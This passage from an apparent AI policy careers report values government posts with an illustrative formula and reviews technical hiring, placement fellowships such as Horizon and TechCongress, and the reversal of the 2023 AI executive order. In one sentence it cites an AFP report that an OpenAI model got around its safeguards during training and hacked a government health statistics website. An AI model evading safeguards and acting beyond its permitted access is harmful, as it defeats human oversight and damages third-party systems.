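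These powers also depend on staff who can tell when a developer's evidence is weak. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 employees, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. If few of them can evaluate a model independently, the office will rely heavily on what companies tell it. One capable specialist could then add a lot, because the legal authority to act on their findings already exists.

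Even a strict approval system for AI releases would miss some dangers that arise before release. AFP reported that an OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. A reviewer who saw models only when they were ready for sale would have been too late to prevent this, just as Kelsey was too late to protect the women who received thalidomide in Merrell's trials. In 1962, Congress responded to that problem by requiring companies to submit safety information before the first human trial. A comparable rule for AI would have to apply before the riskiest training and internal testing began.

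## Estimating what one role is worth

Historians can guess how many births Frances Kelsey protected by looking at countries where thalidomide was sold. For most officials, there is no such comparison. 80,000 Hours has instead tried to value some government posts in dollars, by asking how much money someone outside government would have to move to do as much good.

### The $50 million estimate

In its review of congressional staffing, 80,000 Hours reports hearing of several times when a single aide on an appropriations committee raised or cut a federal agency's budget by about $100 million or more. One senior official thought that adding $100 million to an excellent government programme did as much good as moving about $50 million to similarly promising programmes outside government. 80,000 Hours concluded that an aide on the right committee might do as much good as someone who moved tens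 of millions of dollars to the best programmes in the field. By comparison, it estimated that a programme officer at a charitable foundation could influence up to $10–20 million a year, and that the most successful traders, who could donate their earnings, made around $10 million a year.

The review is undated, but the estimate probably dates from the late 2010s, because the newest statistics are from 2015 and the federal budget is given as about $4 trillion. However, the page also has a photograph from 2023. The review is based on conversations with four people: a serving congressional staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees, one of whom had been a staffer. 80,000 Hours does not name the agencies involved, so nobody else can check whether the aides chose these changes or only carried out what a committee chair wanted. 80,000 Hours warns that more evidence could change its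 conclusions.

The comparison with foundations also favours the aide less than it seems to. The foundation officer's $10–20 million is an annual figure, while the $100 million has no stated time period. If an aide managed one such change in four years on a committee, the equivalent would be $12.5 million a year, within the foundation officer's range.

The official's exchange rate applies only to excellent programmes, and some of the aides had cut budgets. Appropriations committees also divide a limited total, so an extra $100 million for pandemic preparedness may mean $100 million less for something else. The official may have halved the figure for this reason, but 80,000 Hours doesn't explain the halving.

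Budgets are also only one kind of influence. 80,000 Hours heard that staff on authorising committees, which set agencies' duties and policies, can influence less money but have more say over what agencies do with it. That say may matter more to someone worried about dangerous technology. For example, a clause requiring an agency to screen orders for synthetic DNA could prevent a disaster and cost the government almost nothing.

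Lobbyists' incomes show what clients will pay for access to officials. In the study of former Senate aides who became lobbyists, they typically lost about $182,000 a year when their senator left office. 80,000 Hours also cites a report that companies had paid six-figure bonuses to employees who were about to take jobs with congressional leaders, and infers that the companies expected something in return. Some of those bonuses may have been pay that the employees had already earned. All these sums are far less than $50 million, but the price of access may have little to do with what a policy is worth to everyone else.

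### From a large budget to one person's contribution

The $50 million describes a change that an aide might bring about. Someone choosing a career needs to know what they should expect to add by aiming for the job, which is a much smaller number. One way to estimate it is:

*V = p × D × s × (1 − r) × k × (1 − 2h)*

- *V* is the expected value of aiming for the role.
- *p* is the chance of reaching it.
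- *D* is the value of the change if it happens, lasts and does good.
- *s* is the share of the change that one person in the role can bring about.
- *r* is replaceability, the share of that person's results that the next-best holder of the role would also have achieved.
- *k* is persistence, the share of the change that survives later governments, budgets and court rulings.
- *h* is the chance that the change does harm instead of good, and as much of it.

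The last factor, 1 − 2*h*, comes from subtracting the expected harm from the expected good. If a change of size *X* does good with probability 1 − *h* and equal harm with probability *h*, its expected value is (1 − *h*)*X* − *hX* = (1 − 2*h*)*X*.

This formula is illustrative and original to this report, and it assumes that the factors are independent. The inputs in the table are also illustrative, except *D*, the official's $50 million.

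| Factor | Cautious case | Favourable case | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the role (*p*) | 0.2 | 0.5 | × 2.5 |
| Value of the change (*D*) | $50 million | $50 million | none |
| Share one person can bring about (*s*) | 0.2 | 0.8 | × 4 |
| Replaceability (*r*) | 0.7 | 0.2 | × 2.7 |
| Persistence (*k*) | 0.5 | 0.9 | × 1.8 |
| Chance of equal harm (*h*) | 0.3 | 0.3 | none |
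| **Expected value (*V*)** | **$0.12 million** | **$5.8 million** | **× 48** |

In the cautious case, a one-in-five chance of getting the job reduces $50 million to $10 million. The person can cause a fifth of the change, which is worth $2 million. A replacement would have achieved 70 percent of that anyway, which leaves $0.6 million. Half of that doesn't last, which leaves $0.3 million, and allowing for harm reduces it to $0.12 million. This equals donating $12,000 a year for ten years.

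The favourable case is worth 48 times as much as the cautious one, although no single factor improves more than fourfold. The largest contribution comes from *s*. If the only change to the cautious case were that the person could bring about 80 percent of the change instead of 20 percent, the role would be worth $0.48 million. Improving only replaceability would make it worth $0.32 million.

*s* is very hard to estimate. Kao and Ji's figure of about 40 percent doesn't help, because it describes whole teams of House staff, not one aide. A budget increase might need an aide to propose it, a chair to accept it, a counterpart in the other chamber to keep it and a budget official not to cut it. Each of the four could truthfully say that it would not have happened without them, but crediting each with the full increase would count it four times.

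Both cases may also be too optimistic about *p*. Using the 10 percent chance of reaching a senior role that 80,000 Hours assumed in 2019 would halve the cautious estimate. People can easily overestimate these odds by looking at those who have already succeeded. 80,000 Hours found that 102 of the 535 members of the 114th Congress, which began in 2015, were former congressional staffers (almost one in five). But it estimated that a random former staffer had only a 1 in 330 chance of ever being elected to Congress. For someone already in the role, *p* is 1, so the cautious estimate rises to $0.6 million and the favourable one to $11.5 million. A person deciding whether to leave a post should therefore use much higher estimates than a student deciding whether to aim for it.

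If the chance of harm, *h*, is 0.5, the good and the harm cancel out and the role is worth nothing, however powerful it is. At *h* = 0.6, the estimate is a loss of $2.9 million in the favourable case and $0.06 million in the cautious case. Reducing *h* from 0.3 to 0.2 by studying the problem first would raise either estimate by half.

These results assume that a mistake does as much harm as a success does good. If a mistake did twice as much harm, the last factor would be 1 − 3*h*, and the role would be worthless at *h* = 1/3. With *h* still at 0.3, the favourable estimate would fall from $5.8 million to $1.4 million.

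An estimate should weight the cautious and favourable cases by their probabilities rather than treat them as equally likely and take a figure in the middle. If there is a 90 percent chance that the cautious numbers are right and a 10 percent chance that the favourable ones are, the expected value is about $0.68 million, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the favourable case. Most people in that position would therefore achieve much less than this average.

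The formula also covers only one change in one role. An aide who works on several budgets could add up the value of their work on each. A job may also lead to a better one, as it did for George Tenet, who began as a legislative assistant and eventually ran the CIA. 80,000 Hours considers these later opportunities a major benefit of working in Congress, and thinks that in the long run people should probably aim for senior posts in the executive branch. But a later role needs its own *p*, and a career like Tenet's is very unlikely.

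### How replaceable is a capable applicant?

Replaceability, *r*, is the probability that someone else would fill the post multiplied by the share of the applicant's work they would manage to do. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone else would fill the post, and they would achieve 60 percent as much, *r* is 0.3. If someone else would certainly take the job and do it 90 percent as well, *r* is 0.9. An applicant in the first case adds seven times as much as an equally talented applicant in the second.

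A recent job notice from CAISI, the US testing centre, seems to support the idea that good candidates are scarce. The centre was looking for technical staff to evaluate American and foreign AI systems and brief officials on the results. It used a procedure called direct hire, on the grounds that its parent agency, NIST, had "a severe shortage of candidates" in the relevant occupations. Under direct hire, the agency sends everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring official without ranking them.

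However, the shortage is in a whole category of computing jobs at NIST, so the notice isn't evidence that few people applied for this post. The job also comes with little security. CAISI may require a one-year trial period, after which the person has to leave unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The appointment can be extended for up to four years without another competition. These terms could discourage good applicants, but someone who gets the job may not have it long enough to finish anything.

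Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave a similar account to a House committee in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said that it is hard to recruit for government, and harder still to recruit people who can test AI models, because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty". He was also supporting a request for more money, which gave him a reason to emphasise the problem.

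How much another good applicant adds to CAISI depends on its budget. If the centre has vacancies it can't fill, the applicant adds a tester, but if it has already spent its salary budget, they only take a post that someone else would have filled. CAISI's funding had stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. According to FedScoop, a bill before the House would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. More funding would create posts, so each additional specialist would probably be harder to replace for a while.

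Very few new AI PhDs go into government. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes a survey of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. In 2024, the latest year available, nine of them took government jobs, compared with 288 who went to industry and 145 who went to universities. Government's share was 1.96 percent, up from 0.7 percent in 2021.

A low share could mean that the graduates don't want government jobs, that governments offer few of them, or that the graduates aren't eligible. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, and according to Stanford HAI, 55 percent of people who complete PhDs in software-related AI subjects at American universities are non-residents. Governments may not need many PhDs anyway. Under CAISI's notice, applicants need relevant experience and cannot substitute education for it.

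Many less specialised people are interested in government work. The head of NobleReach, a nonprofit that helps technologists enter public service, told a conference that its first cohort had drawn 250 applicants for 20 places, MeriTalk reported in November 2026. The next two cohorts drew 1,300 and 3,000. The head of the Tech Talent Project, which recruits for federal and state governments, said that about 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in serving through her organisation. She disputed that low pay alone keeps experienced people away.

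NobleReach's applicants have become much easier to replace, unless the number of places grew just as fast. But an expression of interest takes only a few minutes, and neither figure measures how many people could test whether an AI model can help with a biological weapon, or how many would stay if they got a job. In 2025, the US tax service's research and analytics group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, according to a government audit that MeriTalk cites.

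Slow hiring could explain why agencies complain of a shortage while thousands of people want these jobs. The head of the Tech Talent Project suggested that agencies test themselves by asking whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. Background checks and paperwork often take so long that the candidate has accepted another job. If slow hiring is the cause, a person who already has a security clearance, or who arrives through a faster route, may be hard to replace even when many equally able people are waiting. An official who could speed up hiring might also add more than any one of the specialists waiting to be hired.

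There is some evidence of what technical staff add to an agency. After the pandemic, US states had to resume checking whether people still qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Federal specialists helped four states do this. A 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, which MeriTalk summarises, estimated that the help raised the share of automatic renewals by 21.6 percentage points compared with other states, and reduced denials for procedural reasons by 8.3 points. This is good evidence that a team of specialists is better than none, but it doesn't show how much worse a second-choice team would have been.

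A replacement might also have achieved the same thing, but later. 80,000 Hours faced this problem when it tried to measure the effect of its own advice in its *Annual Review* of December 2018. One former lawyer, for example, estimated that the advice had brought him into the field two years sooner. To allow for people who would have changed careers anyway, or would have done so eventually, the organisation reduced its credit by less than 20 percent in some cases and more than 80 percent in others. The cautious and favourable values of *r* therefore cover a range that someone with detailed knowledge of each case might plausibly use.

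In the same review, 80,000 Hours reported that donors and researchers typically valued getting someone into a senior role several years earlier at $1–3 million in donations. Most of these roles were outside government. 80,000 Hours knew of significant reasons why the method could overstate the organization's impact. It also listed overestimating career paths, especially junior roles, among the risks to its plans.

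Someone who takes a job another applicant would have filled can still add a specialist to the field. For example, the runner-up for a CAISI job might go to the UK's testing institute instead, and the runner-up there might join a think tank. In that case, *r* overstates how replaceable the first person was. If the runner-up for the CAISI job goes back to designing advertising software, the field doesn't gain a specialist this way.

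Scarcity also undermines the assumption that the factors are independent. When few people can do a job, a qualified applicant is both more likely to get it and harder to replace. Suppose one post has a *p* of 0.5 and an *r* of 0.2, and another has a *p* of 0.1 and an *r* of 0.8. Calculating *p* × (1 − *r*) for each post and averaging the results gives a figure 40 percent higher than multiplying the average *p* by the average 1 − *r*. An estimate for a specific job is therefore much more useful than one for government work in general.

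### The same person in a company, a think tank or an advocacy group

Even a valuable government role is the wrong choice for someone who could do more good elsewhere. If their best alternative is worth $1 million, taking the role adds $4.8 million in value in the favourable case and loses almost $0.9 million in the cautious one. Many people in the field face this kind of choice. According to the *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, an AI research organisation, people who had been through its programmes went on that year to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and UK AISI, among other places.

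The main argument for joining a company is that companies make the most immediate decisions about AI and have far more money than the government. Stanford HAI estimates that private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 14 times what the federal government spent on AI contracts and grants in the twelve years to 2024. Companies also influence the government directly. By 2025 they supplied 37 percent of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI, more than any other group, while academia's share had fallen to 15 percent. So a technical expert at a company may be able to advise lawmakers without working for them.

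But not every employee of a large company has a large *s*. Most of the company's spending goes on building and selling products, and a safety specialist may have no say over it. Kratsios's testimony also suggests that companies can outbid the government for testers, so a company can probably replace a tester who turns it down more easily than CAISI can. Someone who would be one of the few people deciding whether to release a model might still do more good at the company.

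Think tanks have no formal powers, but 80,000 Hours points out that they can influence Congress or the White House if officials trust them. In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours also argues that reversing a harmful government policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report or changing a company's practice.

This matters because the formula uses the same *k* for good and bad changes. Suppose that 50 percent of an official's good work lasts but 90 percent of the harm does, perhaps because agencies are slow to admit mistakes. With *h* at 0.3, the product of the last two factors falls from 0.20 to 0.08 (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.9). If half of a think tank researcher's good work also lasts, but only 20 percent of the harm does, the researcher's figure is 0.29. If everything else were the same, the official would then need to bring about more than three and a half times as large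 a share of the change to be equally valuable. The official quite possibly does, since officials can put an idea into effect and researchers can only recommend it. But the official's advantage is much smaller than their formal powers would suggest.

The case for advocacy can draw on CeSIA's argument about political will and on some evidence about who wins policy disputes in Washington. Baumgartner and colleagues (2014), cited by 80,000 Hours, compared the opposing sides on policy issues. The side with more allies at the top of government, such as the White House or party leaders in Congress, won 78 percent of the time. The side with more former officials among its lobbyists won 63 percent of the time, and the side with more mid-level government allies won 60 percent.

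Powerful allies may join a side because it was going to win anyway, so these percentages don't measure how much an ally adds. Still, they give no reason to think that a mid-level official is more useful to a cause than an experienced lobbyist. These lobbyists had worked in government first, though, so a newcomer who goes straight into advocacy would not have the same advantage.

Differences between people may matter more than differences between employers. 80,000 Hours says that someone especially well suited to a policy role can often have "vastly greater impact" in it, and that a poor fit often leads to burnout. Congress suits people who like fast, sociable and political work, while think tanks suit those who can spend months on a research project. Federal agencies suit people with technical expertise and patience with bureaucracy, and advocacy groups need people who can build coalitions.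 A good fit improves several factors at once. If it raised *p*, *s* and 1 − *r* by 50% each, the cautious estimate would more than triple, to about $0.4 million.

People can also change roles later. 80,000 Hours notes that many people who spend their careers in government work for contractors or research organisations at some point, for example when their party is out of power. It recommends junior think tank posts as preparation for Congress or the executive branch. State government jobs are less competitive and states make policy faster, although a federal law could override the results. If two years at a think tank raised someone's chance of getting a federal role from 20 to 30 percent, the cautious estimate would increase by half, to $0.18 million. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the same decisions were still open two years later.

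## Fellowships and what happens to the people they place

A placement fellowship can get a newcomer into government faster than spending two years at a think tank would. A nonprofit recruits specialists, trains them and finds them a government office to work in for about a year, hoping that this office or another will then hire them. The programmes report that most of their fellows stay in policy or public service. It is much less clear how many would have ended up there anyway, or what difference they make.

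### From application to permanent job

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the Horizon Fellowship, which places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* carries the call for the 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test. Those selected train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they approach host offices, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon, and most start work in the summer. Fellows serve for a year and can sometimes renew for a second. Junior fellows serve for six months and can go only to think tanks.

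Horizon pays the salary and the host office directs the work, so the office gets a specialist for free. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people working in Congress or federal agencies this way, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). A fellow's post often would not exist without the outside money, so the person a fellow displaces is usually the next applicant on the fellowship's list, who may have been nearly as good.

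For 2027, Horizon offers fellows a $130,000 salary, while the average personal staffer in Kao and Ji's data earned under $45,000, so a fellow who wants to stay in a member's office may have to take a large pay cut. In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* that a programme shouldn't pay so much that it attracts people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

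### Three programmes and their costs

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the newest of the three best-known programmes. In its job advert *Senior Program Associate*, it reports more than 80 fellows since 2022 and a further 35 in 2026. Its hosts have included the Commerce and State Departments, DARPA, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment.

TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* reports that the program has placed nearly 140 people since 2015, including 15 in January 2026. It first looked for people with science or engineering backgrounds and has since accepted journalists, economists and public health researchers.

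The Science and Technology Policy Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) are much older and larger. They began in 1973, and AAAS's *Program History* lists 281 fellows in the 2024–25 class and 4,645 alumni. Most applicants need a doctorate. Fellows have worked at more than 20 federal agencies as well as in Congress, and in 2023 AAAS added a rapid-response group of AI fellows for Congress.

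A year-long Horizon fellow in 2027 will cost up to $153,000 in salary, benefits, professional development and moving expenses. Horizon also pays its own staff. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, puts Horizon's expenses at about $5.2 million in the latest year listed. If 20 to 25 fellows started that year, which would fit the totals Horizon reports, it spent roughly $210,000 to $260,000 per fellow. This somewhat overstates the cost of a placement, since the money also pays for workshops, career advice and second-year renewals.

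AAAS divides the costs differently. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, provided the money for its AAAS fellows, a contractor employed them, and AAAS ran the selection and training as a subcontractor, according to the final report on the fellows. Taxpayers, rather than private donors, paid these fellows' salaries.

### What the programmes report

Horizon says in its call for applicants that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. In its job advert, it says "a large majority" have. "Policy" includes think tanks, so the share who work for the government is unclear from either statement.

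Horizon's placement figures also differ slightly. It claims a 100 percent placement rate in its job advert and a matching rate of "nearly 100%" in its call for applicants. Someone who completed the training but never found a host would lower the matching rate but might not count in the placement rate. Placement rates depend on who counts as a fellow. AAAS finalists, for example, become fellows only when they accept an offer from a host, so every AAAS fellow has a placement.

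The main outside assessment is *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations. When Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge reported that all of them had found a host and that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. The figure is slightly lower today, as one would expect as the group grows and ages. Founders Pledge also interviewed several current and former fellows, along with other people in US policy. Every fellow said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, but people tend to speak well of a programme that gave them a job. Although Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, it thought it was too early to judge the programme's effect on careers with confidence.

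TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of 130 fellows, or about 27 percent, had become full-time congressional staff. Elsewhere, TechCongress says that over two-thirds stay in the public sector. Both figures can be true, because many fellows might leave Congress for an agency or a state government.

It also commissioned an evaluation from a consultant, David Shorr, whose *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018) draws on interviews with ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. Shorr writes that the project did not focus on "judging performance or probing for weakness", and he put suggested improvements in a separate confidential report, so his evaluation is more useful as a description of the fellows' work than as an assessment of it. Seven of the ten fellows had used letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had worked on hearings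 and only two had worked on bills. One fellow noticed in their first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Supervisors particularly valued having fellows in meetings with lobbyists, because the fellows could tell whether a technical claim was true.

The USAID report covers 133 AAAS fellows between 2018 and 2022. The contractor that employed the fellows managed the evaluation with AAAS, using surveys, site visits and reports from fellows and their supervisors. Supervisors' feedback was mostly positive, and USAID hired a number of the fellows directly. Many fellows also praised the programme, although several complained about remote work during the pandemic and a badly handled change of contractor. According to the report, 38 fellows spent an average of 50 hours on professional development in one year, but this is weak evidence of what they contributed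 to policy.

In *Fellowship Focus* (2019), AAAS also announced a survey of its alumni. Such a survey needs a high response rate to be convincing, because people who have left policy are probably less likely to answer. Suppose 40 percent of alumni reply and 80 percent of those still work in policy. The share of all alumni still in policy could be anywhere from 32 to 92 percent, depending on what the others are doing.

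### Why a high retention rate proves little

Fellowships select people who already want to work in government. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon had to choose people who were willing to accept public-sector pay in the long run. If it chooses well, most of its fellows will stay in government even if the training and placement make no difference. A programme that accepted undecided people might keep only half of them in government and still change more careers.

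The retention rate also doesn't measure whether fellows affect policy. A fellow who spends ten years at a think tank writing reports that nobody uses counts as a success, while one who stops a badly drafted rule and returns to industry after a year counts as a failure.

The programmes' lists of accomplishments relate more directly to policy, but they are selective. TechCongress' *Our Impact* includes "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act and helping to organise a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The fellows may have done much of this work. But many other people work on any act of Congress, and a donor can't learn from a list of successes how many fellows spent their year on bills that didn't pass.

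Some individual claims are easier to trace. According to the USAID report, one AAAS fellow drafted the agency's first broad funding announcement on pollution and helped coordinate a call for air-quality projects. This led to a programme worth about $20 million in three cities. A researcher could compare the fellow's drafts with the published text and ask colleagues what they had planned before the fellow arrived. Zwetsloot gives the example of a fellow in Horizon's first year who helped run the government's free COVID test and mask programme, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. If the office could not have found anyone else, the fellow's counterfactual impact was large, although the work had little to do with preventing a future catastrophe.

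### Fellows compared with finalists

The best evidence comes from four other US programmes: Foster America, Govern for America, the Public Rights Project and the Presidential Management Fellows, a federal scheme for recent graduates. Sciepura, Wall and Linos, in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, followed 2,141 applicants from 17 cohorts and compared fellows with finalists. The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) defines finalists as applicants who reached the last stage but did not get an offer or a placement. The researchers took job histories from public professional profiles, including up to nine years after people applied.

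The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose 20 percent of fellows worked in government before applying and 70 percent did afterwards, while the finalists' share went from 25 to 45 percent. The fellows' share rose by 50 percentage points and the finalists' by 20, so the estimated effect is 30 points. Subtracting the earlier figures removes any fixed difference between the groups.

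The study's actual estimate was also 30 points in the year after the fellowship. The gap then narrowed but remained eight years after the fellowships began. According to The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?*, finalists were more likely to go into education, professional services or other private-sector work. There was no clear sign that the gap arose because fewer finalists had jobs or more had gone back to university.

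This is fairly strong evidence that a fellowship can change where people work. However, the comparison assumes that both groups' careers would have developed in parallel without the fellowships. Selection panels try to pick the people with the most promising futures in government, and host offices may notice weaknesses that the panels missed. If the panels and offices judge well, some of the 30 points would have appeared without the fellowships. The study also measured government employment, not what anyone achieved there.

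Other programmes may do worse. A report by the researcher Sarah Schacht, described in FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*, reviewed Code for America, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and Fuse Corps, and concluded that such programmes needed to do more to keep people in government after their fellowships. These programmes brought technologists into the public sector, so they may resemble TechCongress more closely than a scheme for new graduates does.

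If Horizon's effect were also 30 percentage points, about three in ten of its fellows would be in policy because of the programme. At $240,000 per fellow, each additional person would cost about $800,000. The illustrative estimates above valued someone already in an influential role at $0.6 million in the cautious case and $11.5 million in the favourable one. The fellowship would therefore cost slightly more than it was worth in the first case and far less in the second. The true return could easily be lower, since many alumni start in junior posts or at think tanks, but this calculation also ignores anything useful fellows do during the fellowship.

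### A better test

A more convincing study would compare applicants just above the selection line with those just below it. If a programme has 100 places, the applicants it ranks 95th and 105th are probably about equally able and committed, and small differences in readers' scores decide who gets in. Any large difference in their later careers is therefore likely to come from the fellowship.

AAAS is well placed to run this test because it already keeps the scores. At least during the USAID contract, three former fellows scored each application, and the top scorers, typically three for every place, went on to a selection committee. The committee scored them again and interviewed about two people per place. Passing the first cutoff therefore makes a fellowship more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and researchers would have to adjust for that. If a third of the people just above the cutoff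 became fellows, and that whole group was 5 percentage points more likely to work in government later than people just below it, the fellowship itself would have raised the fellows' chances by about 15 points.

Horizon may be too small for a study to detect anything but a large effect. Suppose 90 percent of fellows and 60 percent of rejected applicants later work in policy. A simple comparison would need about 32 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If 80 percent of rejected applicants work in policy, it would need about 200 in each group. Comparing applicants just above and just below the selection cutoff usually takes even more people. To reach these numbers, Horizon could pool several years of applicants or run a joint study with TechCongress.

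Tracing policy work would be harder than tracing jobs, since bills don't list the staffers who wrote them. Researchers could ask every applicant in both groups for their three most important pieces of work, then have independent reviewers check drafts and interview colleagues without knowing who had been a fellow. They should also ask about harmful proposals that applicants stopped.

Nobody appears to have published such a study of Horizon, TechCongress or AAAS. Researchers can also no longer run one on new applicants to the Presidential Management Fellows programme. The Trump administration announced an order ending it on 19 February 2025, the week the programme would have named its finalists, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025).

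### Who pays the fellows

The most serious criticism of Horizon is that it might influence policy too much. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker focused partly on catastrophic risks, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

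Three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, wanted to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. His Horizon fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

Critics told Politico that this network was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also feared that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He said congressional fellows should not work on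 subjects where their funders have specific policy interests.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Levine also denied any financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Several Senate offices said that their members made their own decisions or that senior staff supervised the fellows.

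The charge of financial self-interest is weaker than the charge of political influence. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and one of Anthropic's co-founders had publicly opposed licensing, although Altman supported it. The charge that the funder influenced which concerns reached Congress is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks and technology's long-term effects. It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. But the funder could still influence which concerns reach Congress, without instructing fellows, if the programme attracts people who already agree with it.

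Politico showed that the fellows had access, but not that any of them changed a law. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. The most direct lobbying in the article came from someone who wasn't a Horizon fellow, a researcher at RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. He said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers.

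Horizon's defence is a problem for donors who want to reduce catastrophic risk. Fellows with no particular concern about that risk can help only by making offices better informed, and a well-informed office may still choose to take the risk. Fellows who share the funder's concern are more likely to act on it, but Stretton's objection is then much stronger. TechCongress faces a similar problem. It says it avoids candidates with narrow policy agendas, yet one of its fellows told Shorr of having succeeded on Capitol Hill as "an activist more than a technologist".

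Most of the visible changes since 2023 concern funding. In November 2023, Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon would refuse money from donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. Grantable lists 11 institutional funders that gave Horizon a total of $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, provided $11.8 million (39 percent). TechCongress, by comparison, says no funder provides more than 20 percent of its budget. Horizon's next two largest funders, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pass on money from many donors whom they don't have to name, so the public can't tell how independent these sources are of each other.

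Congress does not appear to have changed its ethics or disclosure rules in response. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later repeated Stretton's objection and Horizon's reply. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, had asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon's website already listed fellows' backgrounds, which is how Politico learned about the fellow from OpenAI. A stronger rule could require each office to publish who pays its fellows and which subjects they work on.

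An office can avoid the payment problem by hiring the fellow itself, as the Senate Commerce Committee did with a Horizon fellow. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped government would eventually have enough permanent experts to make programmes like his unnecessary.

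## Reversal, dismissal and harmful policy

A government can dismiss the permanent experts it hires, and a new president can cancel their work. After January 2025, both happened to American officials working on AI. Officials also risk creating a policy that lasts but turns out to be a mistake.

### The 2023 executive order on AI

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies and doesn't need a vote in Congress. This one gave agencies about 150 tasks, many due within a year. Companies training the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. White House science officials wrote a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and researchers with federal grants would have to follow it. Agencies also had to set rules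 for their own use of AI. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, published its interim rules in May 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and the duty to report on training runs lapsed. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make those reports routine, but didn't finish it before Biden left office. Trump's appointees would have had to repeal a finished regulation separately, which usually takes much longer than signing an order.

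More of the work survived the revocation than one might expect. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created in November 2023 at Biden's direction, became CAISI in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance on agencies' use of AI with its own. The IRS had to rewrite its policy twice, and in February 2026 it brought back a panel of internal experts to review its riskiest uses of AI. Work on the DNA screening framework also continued, but on uncertain terms, because Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it.

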